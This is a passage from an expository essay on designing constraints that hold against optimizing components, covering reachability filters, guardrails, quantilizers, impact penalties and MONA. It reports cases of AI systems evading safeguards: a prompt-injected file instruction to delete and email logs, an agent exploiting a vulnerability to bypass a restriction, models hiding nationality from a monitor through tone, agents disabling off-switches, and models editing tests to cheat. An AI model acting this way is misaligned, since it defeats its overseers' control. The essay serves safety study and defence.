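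## Designing constraints that hold under search

If a component searches for ways around a constraint, the constraint has to cover options that nobody has listed. Engineers can partly achieve this by planning for the worst the component could do instead of trying to predict what it will do.

### A game against the component

Control engineers have a method for this called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It splits the influences on a system between a controller, which tries to keep the system safe, and a disturbance, which stands for whatever the controller doesn't choose. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One is the controller, and the other is the disturbance, which the analysis assumes is trying to get too close. An engineer computes every state from which the second aircraft could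 succeed, however well the first one flew. Those states are unsafe even if the aircraft are still far apart. The remaining states form the safe set, from which the controller can guarantee safety.

Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest hazard, with negative values inside the hazard. The value of a starting state x is

V(x) = inf_d sup_u min_t l(x_t)

where u is what the controller does, d is what the disturbance does, and x_t is the state at time t. V(x) is the smallest margin that ever occurs when the controller does its best to keep the margin large and the disturbance does its best to make it small. The safe set contains the states where V(x) is at least zero.

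The disturbance has a small advantage in this game because it can respond at every moment to the controller's current choice, but not to later ones. Bansal and colleagues mean that, whatever the controller chooses, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for that choice, not that a disturbance such as wind really reacts to a pilot. When the disturbance is an optimizer, the assumption may be literally true, because training may have adapted the optimizer to the way the controller responds.

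Suppose a warehouse vehicle is heading for a picker who is standing still. The safety supervisor can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and the scheduler can push against the brakes by up to d. Whatever the scheduler's objective, the worst it can do is push as hard as possible. If the vehicle is x metres away and moving at speed v, the gap left when it stops is

V = x − v² / (2(2 − d))

| Scheduler's push, d (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop from 2 m/s |
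|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m |
| 1 | 2 m |
| 1.5 | 4 m |
| 2 | The vehicle never stops |

A vehicle 3 metres from the picker is in the safe set if the scheduler's push is 1, but outside it if the push is 1.5. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result behind this pattern. If a controller can keep a system within some set of states against a large range of disturbances, the same policy works against any smaller range within it, because that range contains no new disturbances. Giving the component more freedom can therefore shrink the safe set but never enlarge it.

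The company can also use this result to recover lost output. If every brake command also cuts power to the motor, the scheduler's push falls to zero, and the vehicle can safely come twice as close as it could with a push of 1.

An analyst who uses STPA assumes the worst about the environment, but usually not about a component inside the system boundary. Control theory already has a way to represent a component as an opponent. In a reachability analysis, the engineer can treat any component's actions as part of the disturbance. The engineer doesn't need to know the scheduler's objective, and the guarantee still holds after further training or a change of objective, as long as the scheduler's powers over the vehicle stay the same.

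Engineers enforce the constraint with a filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds. One, the switching filter, leaves the component alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then takes over. It interferes very little, but the motion can become jerky if the component keeps returning to the edge. An optimizer will do this if it scores best there.

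The other kind uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining margin and limits how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is zero when h is zero and rises with h. If α(h) = h, a vehicle with 2 metres of margin may lose it at up to 2 metres per second, and one with half a metre may lose it at up to half a metre per second. From the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the component's own. Finding a suitable h is the hard part because no general method exists.

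### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only the disturbances in the model. Fisac and colleagues had a small drone learn by trial and error to follow a vertical path near the ground while a filter kept it from crashing. They then switched on a fan, which pushed the drone in a way their model did not include. A filter that relied on the original model could let the drone hit the ground. Their improved version compared the drone's motion with the model's predictions, detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the affected region.

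A designer could avoid such surprises by assuming very large disturbances, but the safe set might then be too small for useful work. The warehouse scheduler raises a similar problem, because a model from before the software upgrade would not include the scheduler's power to close picking jobs. A guarantee based on that model would not cover plan C, in which vehicles drive fast through an occupied aisle because the records show it as empty.

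The standard method also assumes that the controller knows the true state. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) points out that a filter working from an estimate may intervene only after the real system has become unsafe. It treats unexpected measurements as a second adversary, whose power is limited according to how uncertain the estimate is. In simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that the standard filter allowed. But the limits assume ordinary sensor noise, and a scheduler that can edit a record can introduce an error of any size. The method also guarantees a probability of safety only at each moment, which is weaker than guaranteeing the same probability over a whole journey.

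Finding the safe set also takes a lot of computation. The usual method divides each state variable into a grid, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the five-variable car that Wang and colleagues use as their example needs 10 billion points, and two such cars together would need 10 billion times as many. For larger systems, engineers can split the problem into parts or train a neural network to approximate V. Wang and colleagues recommend learned methods when there are many variables, but an approximation may be wrong in places, and an optimizer may find those places.

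### A certificate for agents that use tools

An AI agent that edits files has no position or speed, but the same reasoning can apply. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, describe the agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether it is in a protected directory. They then calculate the highest probability of irreversible harm within k more steps:

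V_k(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

The maximum runs over the tool calls the filter permits in situation s, and P is the probability that call a leads to situation s′. Once harm has occurred, V is 1. In the formula, the agent makes the permitted call most likely to end in harm at every step, so the result is an upper bound on the probability of harm for any agent behind the filter.

Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and use the worst values the data can't rule out. They tested this in a simulated file system, with logs from a scripted agent that had never caused harm. A filter that treated the estimates as exact certified zero risk, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The filter that used the worst-case values blocked the adversary completely, because it treated rarely seen calls as potentially dangerous.

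They then put seven controllers behind that filter: the scripted agent, and language models of three sizes, each at two settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of runs in which a controller caused harm ranged from 0 to 85 percent. With it, the controllers caused no harm in 1,050 runs. The language models were small, but the certificate doesn't depend on the agent being weak.

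The guarantee depends on the facts and possible outcomes that the engineers list. The facts must include everything about the past that affects what happens next, and the guarantee fails if the engineers omit a possible outcome of a call. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact recording whether the agent had received confirmation, a statistical test on the logs revealed the problem. They warn that such a test can show that a set of facts is inadequate, but not that it is adequate.

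Worst-case planning can also be too restrictive. On a small grid where Baheri and Wei could calculate the true risk, one filter certified a worst-case risk of 7.2 percent when the true risk was 0.9 percent, and it forbade about half of the available moves.

### Enforcing the constraint at the resource

A designer who removes a dangerous power no longer has to predict how a component might use it. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) count redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

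Dulac and colleagues prefer to eliminate hazards, for example with safer materials, simpler designs, or connectors shaped so that technicians can't join the wrong wires. These connectors work whether the technician is tired, hurried or badly trained, so their designer doesn't need to anticipate why a technician might make a mistake.

In the warehouse, a locked gate at the entrance to each aisle could do the same job. The gate would open only after a switch had cut power to the vehicles inside and they had stopped. Neither plan B, in which vehicles speed between sensor readings, nor plan C would then endanger anybody. The drawback is that vehicles can't move parcels in an aisle while someone is picking there.

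A speed governor on each motor would reduce output less. It would stop plan B because it limits the motor's speed instead of the sensor readings. But if the aisle records determine when the governor acts, plan C still works. The designer has to protect the information that triggers a constraint as well as the mechanism that enforces it.

The bank in Yu and colleagues' experiment limited each transfer to $1,000, and a model got around the limit by splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. A daily cap on the total leaving the account would apply however the model split the sum within that day.

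In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied how many of an AI agent's rules can be enforced by ordinary code, which they call a symbolic guardrail. For example, an airline can tell its agent in a prompt not to cancel a flight that has already flown, or it can program the booking system to reject the cancellation.

Researchers examined the rules for three simulated agents, which handled airline bookings, in-car functions and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74 percent, and simple checks were enough for 95 percent of those 93. The share that code could enforce was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57. Language models had written the medical-records rules, some with an automated form of STPA.

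The remaining rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One rule, for example, barred the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, and it's hard to write code that determines what counts as asking.

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without guardrails. Both versions had the full rules in their prompts.

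| Agent | Model | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Task success, no guardrails | Task success, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to make the medical agent break its rules, the violation rate without guardrails rose to 62 percent. With guardrails, the rate was zero in every test because the same code defined violations and blocked them. The zero rate therefore shows that the checks ran, not that the rules prevented all harm.

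Guardrails did not reduce task success for any of the agents, although engineers often expect them to make an agent less useful. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents but not for the airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then try a permitted alternative. The same message could help an optimizer learn exactly what a check covers.

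Some of the guardrails also rely on information from the agent. To confirm that a customer owns a ticket, one guardrail compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent supplies. An agent could get past this check by looking up the owner's ID and entering it. The check would be stronger if the booking system took the ID directly from the customer's login.

People who build agents also favour enforcement outside the model. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*. One interviewee described an agent that wrote scripts for nearly an hour, found a vulnerability and bypassed a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another described thousands of sub-agents that lost track of their instructions when their contexts overflowed, and deleted a user's home directory.

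Lyu and colleagues advise developers to enforce high-risk constraints "below the prompt layer". Developers can intercept tool calls, give the agent as little access as possible, confine it to a sandbox, and require human approval for dangerous actions. About 81 percent of survey respondents rated this approach effective, though that figure measures professional opinion, not results. Code is harder to ignore than an instruction, but the broadcasting incident suggests that a capable agent can search it for flaws. The agent needed a vulnerability to get through, so software was probably already enforcing that restriction.

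### Permitting instead of forbidding

A guardrail that rejects particular calls is still a block-list, so it permits anything its author didn't think of. The Arbital entry on the nearest unblocked strategy recommends having an AI work within conservative categories of approved strategies, instead of a growing space of all possible strategies minus the forbidden ones.

The two arrangements differ most when a component gains a new option, which a block-list allows by default and an allow-list forbids. If the warehouse designer had listed the commands the scheduler could use, the software upgrade would not have made plan C available, because "close job" would not have been on the list.

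Nobody can list every acceptable action in a rich domain, so the designer needs categories. The Alignment Forum entry *conservative concept* explains how a system might learn suitable ones from examples. Suppose someone approves the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19. The simplest category that fits might be all odd numbers, but that includes numbers far larger than any example. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and much narrower. A list of the four approved numbers would be narrower still, but it would permit nothing new.

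The entry applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito. A system that learns the simplest difference between burritos and other objects may accept a poisoned burrito, because none of its examples taught it to avoid poison. Its designers could add examples of poisoned burritos, but would need one for each kind of poison. A conservative category excludes most poisons without anyone having to list them, because poisoned burritos differ from the approved ones. The category has to describe the burrito itself, not a picture of it, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

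The AI could apply the same principle to its plans, for example by buying ingredients from a shop and cooking them instead of inventing a new way to assemble food. If an unusual step seemed much better, the AI could flag it for a person to check. According to the entry, strong optimization might still find a dangerous option within the category.

Allow-lists can also forbid a lot of harmless activity. Baheri and Wei compared their filter with an allow-list that permitted a call only if the logs contained at least ten examples of it in the same situation. The allow-list forbade 80.2 percent of the 96 combinations of situation and call, while their filter forbade 4.2 percent. Both stopped the adversary, and a competent agent succeeded in 99 percent of runs with either. The allow-list did so well because the test used the same task as the logs. An agent with a new task could have used only about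 19 combinations.

Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. In the simulated file system, an agent could delete a file outside the protected directory and then send an email. Baheri and Wei counted this sequence as harmful, even though either call might be acceptable alone. An agent with 20 permitted calls can make about 10 trillion sequences of ten calls, far too many for anyone to check.

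Baheri and Wei make permission depend on the situation. After the agent deletes a file, their system records the deletion, and the filter can then block the agent from sending anything. The safe set generalizes this rule. If the system starts inside the set and the filter permits only actions that keep it there, no sequence of permitted actions can take it out, however long the sequence is. The designer then only has to check single steps instead of whole sequences.

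This works only if the recorded situation includes whatever makes the combination dangerous. Mylius's hypothetical language model preserved information across memory resets by making small changes to files. A filter that recorded only which files the model had opened would miss this, because the danger is in the files' contents. Only 5 of Hong and colleagues' 93 enforceable rules needed checks on the order of calls or the flow of information, which is some reassurance. But two of their three agents had narrow consumer tasks, and people who write rules may think of dangerous actions more readily than dangerous combinations.

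### Analyzing again after each change

Every design so far relies on assumptions that can become false. Leveson proposes that engineers derive their leading indicators from such assumptions. They write down what must remain true for a constraint to work, then decide what they would observe if it stopped being true. For the warehouse, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Warning sign |
|---|---|
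| The scheduler can't change the aisle records | A picking job closes while the picker's scanner is still in the aisle |
| The speed readings show how fast vehicles go | A vehicle covers the distance between two sensors faster than its readings allow |
| Obeying the speed rule costs output | Output barely falls after the rule takes effect |

The first sign would reveal plan C, and the second would reveal plan B. The third could reveal either plan, or it could mean that the scheduler had found a harmless substitute. None of them requires gradual drift, so they can work even if the scheduler switches plans overnight.

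Blocked attempts also provide useful feedback. When Baheri and Wei put their largest language model behind the filter, the filter blocked only the 39 deletions that the hidden instructions had requested. An operator who looked at the records of those calls could have discovered the attack that the filter prevented. When one constraint blocks many attempts, an analyst knows to look for workarounds to that constraint.

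When the filter blocks fewer attempts, the component may have learned to behave safely or only to avoid triggering the filter. Analysts should therefore compare the number of blocked attempts with an independent measure of the hazard, such as how close vehicles come to people.

As one such measure, Dietterich (2025) proposes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that engineers also count counterfactual near misses, in which a car would have come too close to someone if that person had not reacted. For example, a car can pass a pedestrian at the required distance of 2 metres only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way, and its records will show no violation. In the warehouse, a picker stepping back from a speeding vehicle would count. Dietterich notes that AI still needs methods for detecting such cases.

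*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes building continuous checks into warehouse robots. Negri, who leads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, used STPA to analyze a robot that carries goods among human workers. He identified nine unsafe control actions and derived eight safety requirements. The original design could only continue or make an emergency stop, and its human operator received only periodic logs.

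Negri adds a runtime safety supervisor with three parts. A monitor checks for failing sensors, delays and conditions unlike those in the training data. A state predictor estimates upcoming risks, and a decision engine can slow the robot, change its mode or stop it. If a safety indicator worsens by more than 5 percent, staff must investigate within 24 hours.

In one of his scenarios, a change in lighting reduces the perception system's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over three months. If the decline were steady and the 5 percent threshold applied to accuracy, the alarm would go off after about ten weeks. That is soon enough to catch slow decay, but a planner that finds a workaround in an afternoon could use it for weeks before the alarm.

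The proposed supervisor is still in development. Negri states in his slides that the design satisfies all eight requirements, but as of March 2026 he had not scheduled the 30-day pilot with 10 robots or the six-month field trial with 120. The nine causal scenarios he presents include hidden workers, overloaded computers and lost messages. None involves a path planner that learns to avoid triggering the supervisor, so an analyst would need to add that case once the supervisor was part of the design.

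Dietterich argues that engineers should never treat a design as finished and should keep the design process "on standby", with its alternatives and tools ready when a new hazard appears. He observes that optimizing for cost or weight tends to push a design to the edge of what is feasible, where it handles known hazards well but is vulnerable to unknown ones. He also warns that general-purpose AI lacks a defined range of operating conditions and changes very often, which makes it hard to know when to reopen the design.

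A new constraint is one clear reason to repeat the analysis, and a new model is another. Lyu and colleagues report that an agent's behaviour can change when the supplier updates the underlying model, even if the agent's developers have changed nothing. Test results for the old model may then be worthless. A worst-case certificate like Baheri and Wei's remains valid for a new model, but not after a change to the tools, permissions or environment. The choice of safeguard therefore affects how often designers have to repeat the analysis.

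In a rich domain, the rounds of analysis may never end. Engineers can get through them faster by running the optimizer in simulation under the proposed rule and examining what it selects. The warehouse scheduler would probably find plan B in simulation, before any vehicle moved, but it would find plan C only if the simulation allowed it to close picking jobs.

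## Reducing the incentive to get around a constraint

Gates, caps and filters limit what a component can do. A designer can also change the component's objective or how it searches, so that workarounds score lower or rarely come up. Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle is the most ambitious version of this idea. Under it, the design of an advanced AI should never put the AI in conflict with its operators, so no part of the AI should search for ways past its safeguards.

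Suppose engineers don't want an AI to use the internet. If they only disconnect the computer, the AI may still search for a way online, and they are relying on that search to fail. The AI may try routes they never considered, such as sending phone signals by varying how the computer accesses its memory. Yudkowsky wants them to first build an AI that wouldn't go online even with a connection, then disconnect the computer anyway. He compares the disconnection to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they design the reactor not to melt down.

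A safety engineer would reply that the containment shell must be thick enough to survive a meltdown, even if the core is expected to stay intact. Similarly, a safeguard has to hold against a component that searches for ways around it, even if the designers believe that no such search is happening, because training can select for workarounds that nobody intended. Under STPA, a safeguard doesn't excuse an unsafe command, and it would be equally unwise to leave out a safeguard because a component seems harmless.

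Nobody yet knows how to fully implement the principle. A capable component that searches widely, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, will come across the option of disabling its off-switch. Existing methods reduce the incentive to use such options, or the chance of selecting them, but don't eliminate either.

### Choosing from the better ordinary options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a component called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of options, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

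Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this useful. If the baseline gives option a the probability D(a), the quantilizer selects it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each option does and adding up the results gives a limit on expected harm:

expected harm of quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of baseline

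This holds even if the score ignores harm completely. Suppose the baseline consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, and q is 10 percent, so the quantilizer picks from the best 100:

| How the component chooses | Probability of harm if 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful | Probability of harm if 100 plans in 1,000 are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the baseline | 0.1% | 10% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | At most 1% | At most 100% |
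| Maximizer | 100% if the harmful plan scores best | 100% if any harmful plan scores best |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who selects too hard by the wrong standard may end up choosing only from bad apples.

The last column of the table shows why the limit is useless when harmful plans are common in the baseline. The 100 harmful plans could fill the entire top 10 percent, and the quantilizer would then do harm every time. The five-plan warehouse example has the same problem. Plans A, B and C are all harmful and outscore the rest, so a quantilizer that picked from the top 60 percent would never choose a safe plan.

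A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on its baseline, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. Records of human work are an obvious source, but if workers have drifted into taking shortcuts, as Rasmussen found, the records will include those shortcuts, and a quantilizer that ranks plans by output will favour them.

MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor 1/q can compound. Suppose an accident requires three unusual steps in a row, and workers take each step once in 1,000 opportunities. They would take all three about once in a billion. A quantilizer with q set to 10 percent could take each step once in 100 and all three once in a million, 1,000 times as often as the workers. A designer can avoid this compounding by having the quantilizer choose whole plans instead of single steps, but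 then needs a baseline for whole plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. A maximizer, a program trained to get the highest score, made the robot lean forward until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the best-scoring fraction of recorded human runs, and they did better than the maximizers on all three tasks.

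The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation of all the runs. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q at 1 percent did much better than imitation, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball data included only 380 recorded games, so the top 1 percent would have been about four games, which is very little to learn from.

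According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. Best-of-n sampling has a limit similar to a quantilizer's, since it makes any response at most n times as likely as before. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true score eventually falls as n grows. A quantilizer's designer would have to choose q to stop near the point where the true score peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show where that is.

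### Penalizing side effects

A quantilizer limits how unusual an option may be. A designer can instead penalize options by how much they change the world, and so does not have to list every kind of damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent its main reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward, the agent estimates Q_i(s, a), the most it could earn in future if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward alone. It compares this with Q_i(s, ∅), the amount it could earn after doing nothing for one step. The penalized reward is

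R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and the agent could earn 10 from each after doing nothing. If a shortcut breaks a machine and reduces one of these to 4, the change is 6 out of 20, or 0.3. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 0.2, so it takes the shortcut only if the main reward rises by more than that.

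The method works because many goals depend on the same things. A broken machine hinders nearly any goal that involves making something, including the one the designer forgot to specify. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent a side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random reward could be enough in larger simulated worlds.

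An agent can also game the penalty. In the grid worlds, small differences in how the researchers measured change produced very different behaviour:

| How the penalty measured change | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| From the state at the start | Stopped a pallet that was already on its way to a worker |
| From the state if the agent had never acted | Rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break |
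| Counting only losses of ability | Disabled its off-switch, since staying on increased what it could achieve |

The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the penalty counted the vase as a side effect for as long as it stayed intact. Putting it back ended the penalty. The version in the formula avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and it counts gains as well as losses. It passed all five tests when the agent could plan ahead with a perfect model of its world, but an agent that learned without such a model still disabled its off-switch.

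*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which studies a related penalty, warns that there may be other bad incentives that nobody has considered. One possibility is that the agent builds a second agent. The first can then do nothing, which keeps its penalty at zero, while the second pursues the main reward without restriction. *Subagents and impact measures* concludes that this would mostly defeat the use of attainable utility to limit an agent's power, at least when the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. A penalty that predicted the second agent's effects might penalize the first agent for them when it built the second.

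*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers.

A side-effect penalty would do little for the warehouse in any case, because the method is better suited to preventing lasting damage than to reducing risk. A vehicle that speeds past a picker without touching anyone leaves almost nothing changed, so the penalty for plan B would be small until there was an accident.

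### Reading incentives from a diagram

In plans B and C, the scheduler gains by influencing what its supervisor sees. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to look for such gains in advance. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the component's decision and another its utility, meaning the score it maximizes. For the warehouse, the diagram might look like this:

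```
scheduler's commands --> vehicle speeds ------------> parcels per hour (score)
        |                     |                              ^
        |                     v                              |
        |               speed readings --> slow orders ------+
        |                                      ^
        +--------------> aisle records --------+
```

To find out whether the scheduler could gain by influencing some variable X, an analyst looks for a path along the arrows from the decision through X to the score. Everitt and colleagues prove that without such a path, the component has no incentive to control X, whatever the quantities involved. If there is a path, it may or may not have one.

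In the warehouse, plan C uses the path from the commands through the aisle records and the slow orders to the score. Plan B uses another path, through the vehicle speeds, the speed readings and the slow orders. An STPA control structure contains most of the same parts, but it doesn't show arrows leading to the score. An analyst could add the score and trace the paths in a few minutes.

A designer can remove the incentive by cutting the path at any point. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an algorithm recommends posts to maximize clicks, and it can get more clicks by making users more predictable by changing their opinions. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases its reward, but the algorithm still has an incentive to recommend posts the user would like. This fails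 if the model's predictions already include the effect of earlier posts.

For plan C, the designer could stop the scheduler from closing picking jobs, which removes the arrow to the aisle records. The designer could instead have the score count the parcels the vehicles would have moved without slow orders. That removes the arrow from the slow orders to the score, so neither plan B nor plan C has an advantage over driving fast openly.

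But the slow orders were also all that kept the scheduler from choosing plan A. Once they no longer lower plan A's score, that score returns to 120, and the scheduler will choose plan A every time. The sensors will detect the speeding and the supervisor will slow the vehicles, so staff are safe only if the supervisor always acts in time. Removing a component's incentive to evade a supervisor can therefore also remove its incentive to act safely without one. The change may still be worthwhile, because the supervisor can respond only to speeding that the sensors detect.

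The method doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it doesn't work well for causal relationships that change over time. A component with no incentive to affect a variable may still do so as a side effect. An analyst who doesn't know that the scheduler can close picking jobs will also leave out that arrow, just as they would in a control structure.

### Rewarding only the next step

A workaround often takes several steps, and the early ones lead to reward only later. Closing a picking job moves no parcels, for example, but it lets the scheduler drive faster afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the earlier step, so it can teach a component to prepare a workaround.

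Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to prevent this at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training chooses an action to maximize the reward it brings now plus all expected later rewards. MONA instead maximizes

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. In the terms of a causal influence diagram, its current decision has no path to a later reward that counts towards its objective. Closing a picking job while the picker is still in the aisle would earn nothing immediately, and an overseer would have no reason to approve it.

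Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for writing tests depended on whether each test was correct, but not on whether the tests covered the problem. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate tests of whether the code worked.

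In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to approve or reject it. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but for an English applicant with identical finances it stressed how little money was left over. The monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

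The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information. The hiding therefore did not require the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues think the model probably tended not to mention nationality even before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

In the third setting, a small grid world, an agent could block a camera with one box and then score twice. Agents trained with MONA avoided this, while agents that planned over more steps learned to do it.

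The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this changed the outcome and therefore earned approval. For the protection to work, an overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without waiting to see whether it works.

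MONA also can't prevent a workaround that is rewarded within a single step. The programming model could have written code that just returned the answers its tests expected. In the warehouse, if each step covers a minute of driving, plan B produces its extra output within one step. The agent may also learn to mislead the overseer, since approval is part of its reward. Designers can shorten the steps until an overseer can judge each one, but the overseer then has to make more judgements, and the agent has less room to find good plans of its own.

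### Making it acceptable to stop

A designer can reduce the pressure on a constraint by making the forbidden options less rewarding or less likely, but it may be easier to raise the score of the best permitted option. The designer can do this by giving a good score to a component that stops and reports that it can't do the task within the rules. In Jiang and Tang's travel example, where no permitted plan reaches Tokyo on time, a full score for a correct refusal would reduce the pressure to zero.

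*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides the best test of a simple version of this approach. The researchers took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or by creating a value that counts as equal to anything. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were flawed.

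GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of one set of realistic software tasks that had been made unsolvable, and o3 on 49 percent. The models had been told to stop, but after a failed submission the program reported the failure and let them try again. The researchers then added a phrase the models could submit to ask for a person's help. Submitting it ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9 percent and o3's to 12 percent, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

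Part of the improvement may be mechanical, since a model that has ended its run can't cheat later in it, but that is still useful in practice. The results suggest that an instruction to stop works much better for some models when the system gives them a definite way to stop.

This experiment gave the models a way out but didn't train them to use it. Anthropic came closer to rewarding the report itself when it rewarded an intermediate version of Mythos 5 for accepting failure on impossible tasks. However, the published scores cover only the model's reasoning.

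The reward for stopping and reporting that a task can't be done within the constraint should be higher than the average reward for a workaround but lower than that for an honest attempt. Suppose success earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a workaround earns 1 unless a monitor catches it, in which case it earns nothing. If the monitor catches 70 percent of workarounds, they earn 0.3 on average, so a reward of 0.5 for stopping meets both conditions. If the monitor catches only 30 percent, workarounds earn 0.7 on average, and a reward high enough to prevent them would also make the component give up on tasks it could probably finish. The designer can avoid this problem by rewarding only correct reports, but that requires knowing which tasks are impossible within the constraint. This is feasible in training, where the designer can build tasks with no permitted solution,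 but much harder once the component is in use.

### Why people restore the stronger search

Most of these methods make a component less effective at raising its score. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 account of Google DeepMind's plans, argues that a general limit on optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile, since it would restrict an agent's planning even where planning is harmless. The paper instead favours MONA's narrower restriction on the time horizon used in training.

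That restriction can also make it harder for an agent to learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In January 2025, they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time and to improve monitoring first. They expected MONA to become more worthwhile as agents became capable of evading monitors, and they recommended considering it earlier where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

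Developers and users can usually restore the stronger search by changing one setting. If a manager lowers a quantilizer's q from 10 percent to 1 percent, output will probably rise, but the limit on expected harm will also rise, from 10 times the baseline's to 100 times. A manager can also lower λ, the weight on a side-effect penalty, and may have good reason to, because in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. The gain appears in the next output report in each case, but the added risk may not become apparent for years. Rasmussen described a pressure towards efficiency in organizations, and it applies to these settings as much as to maintenance budgets.

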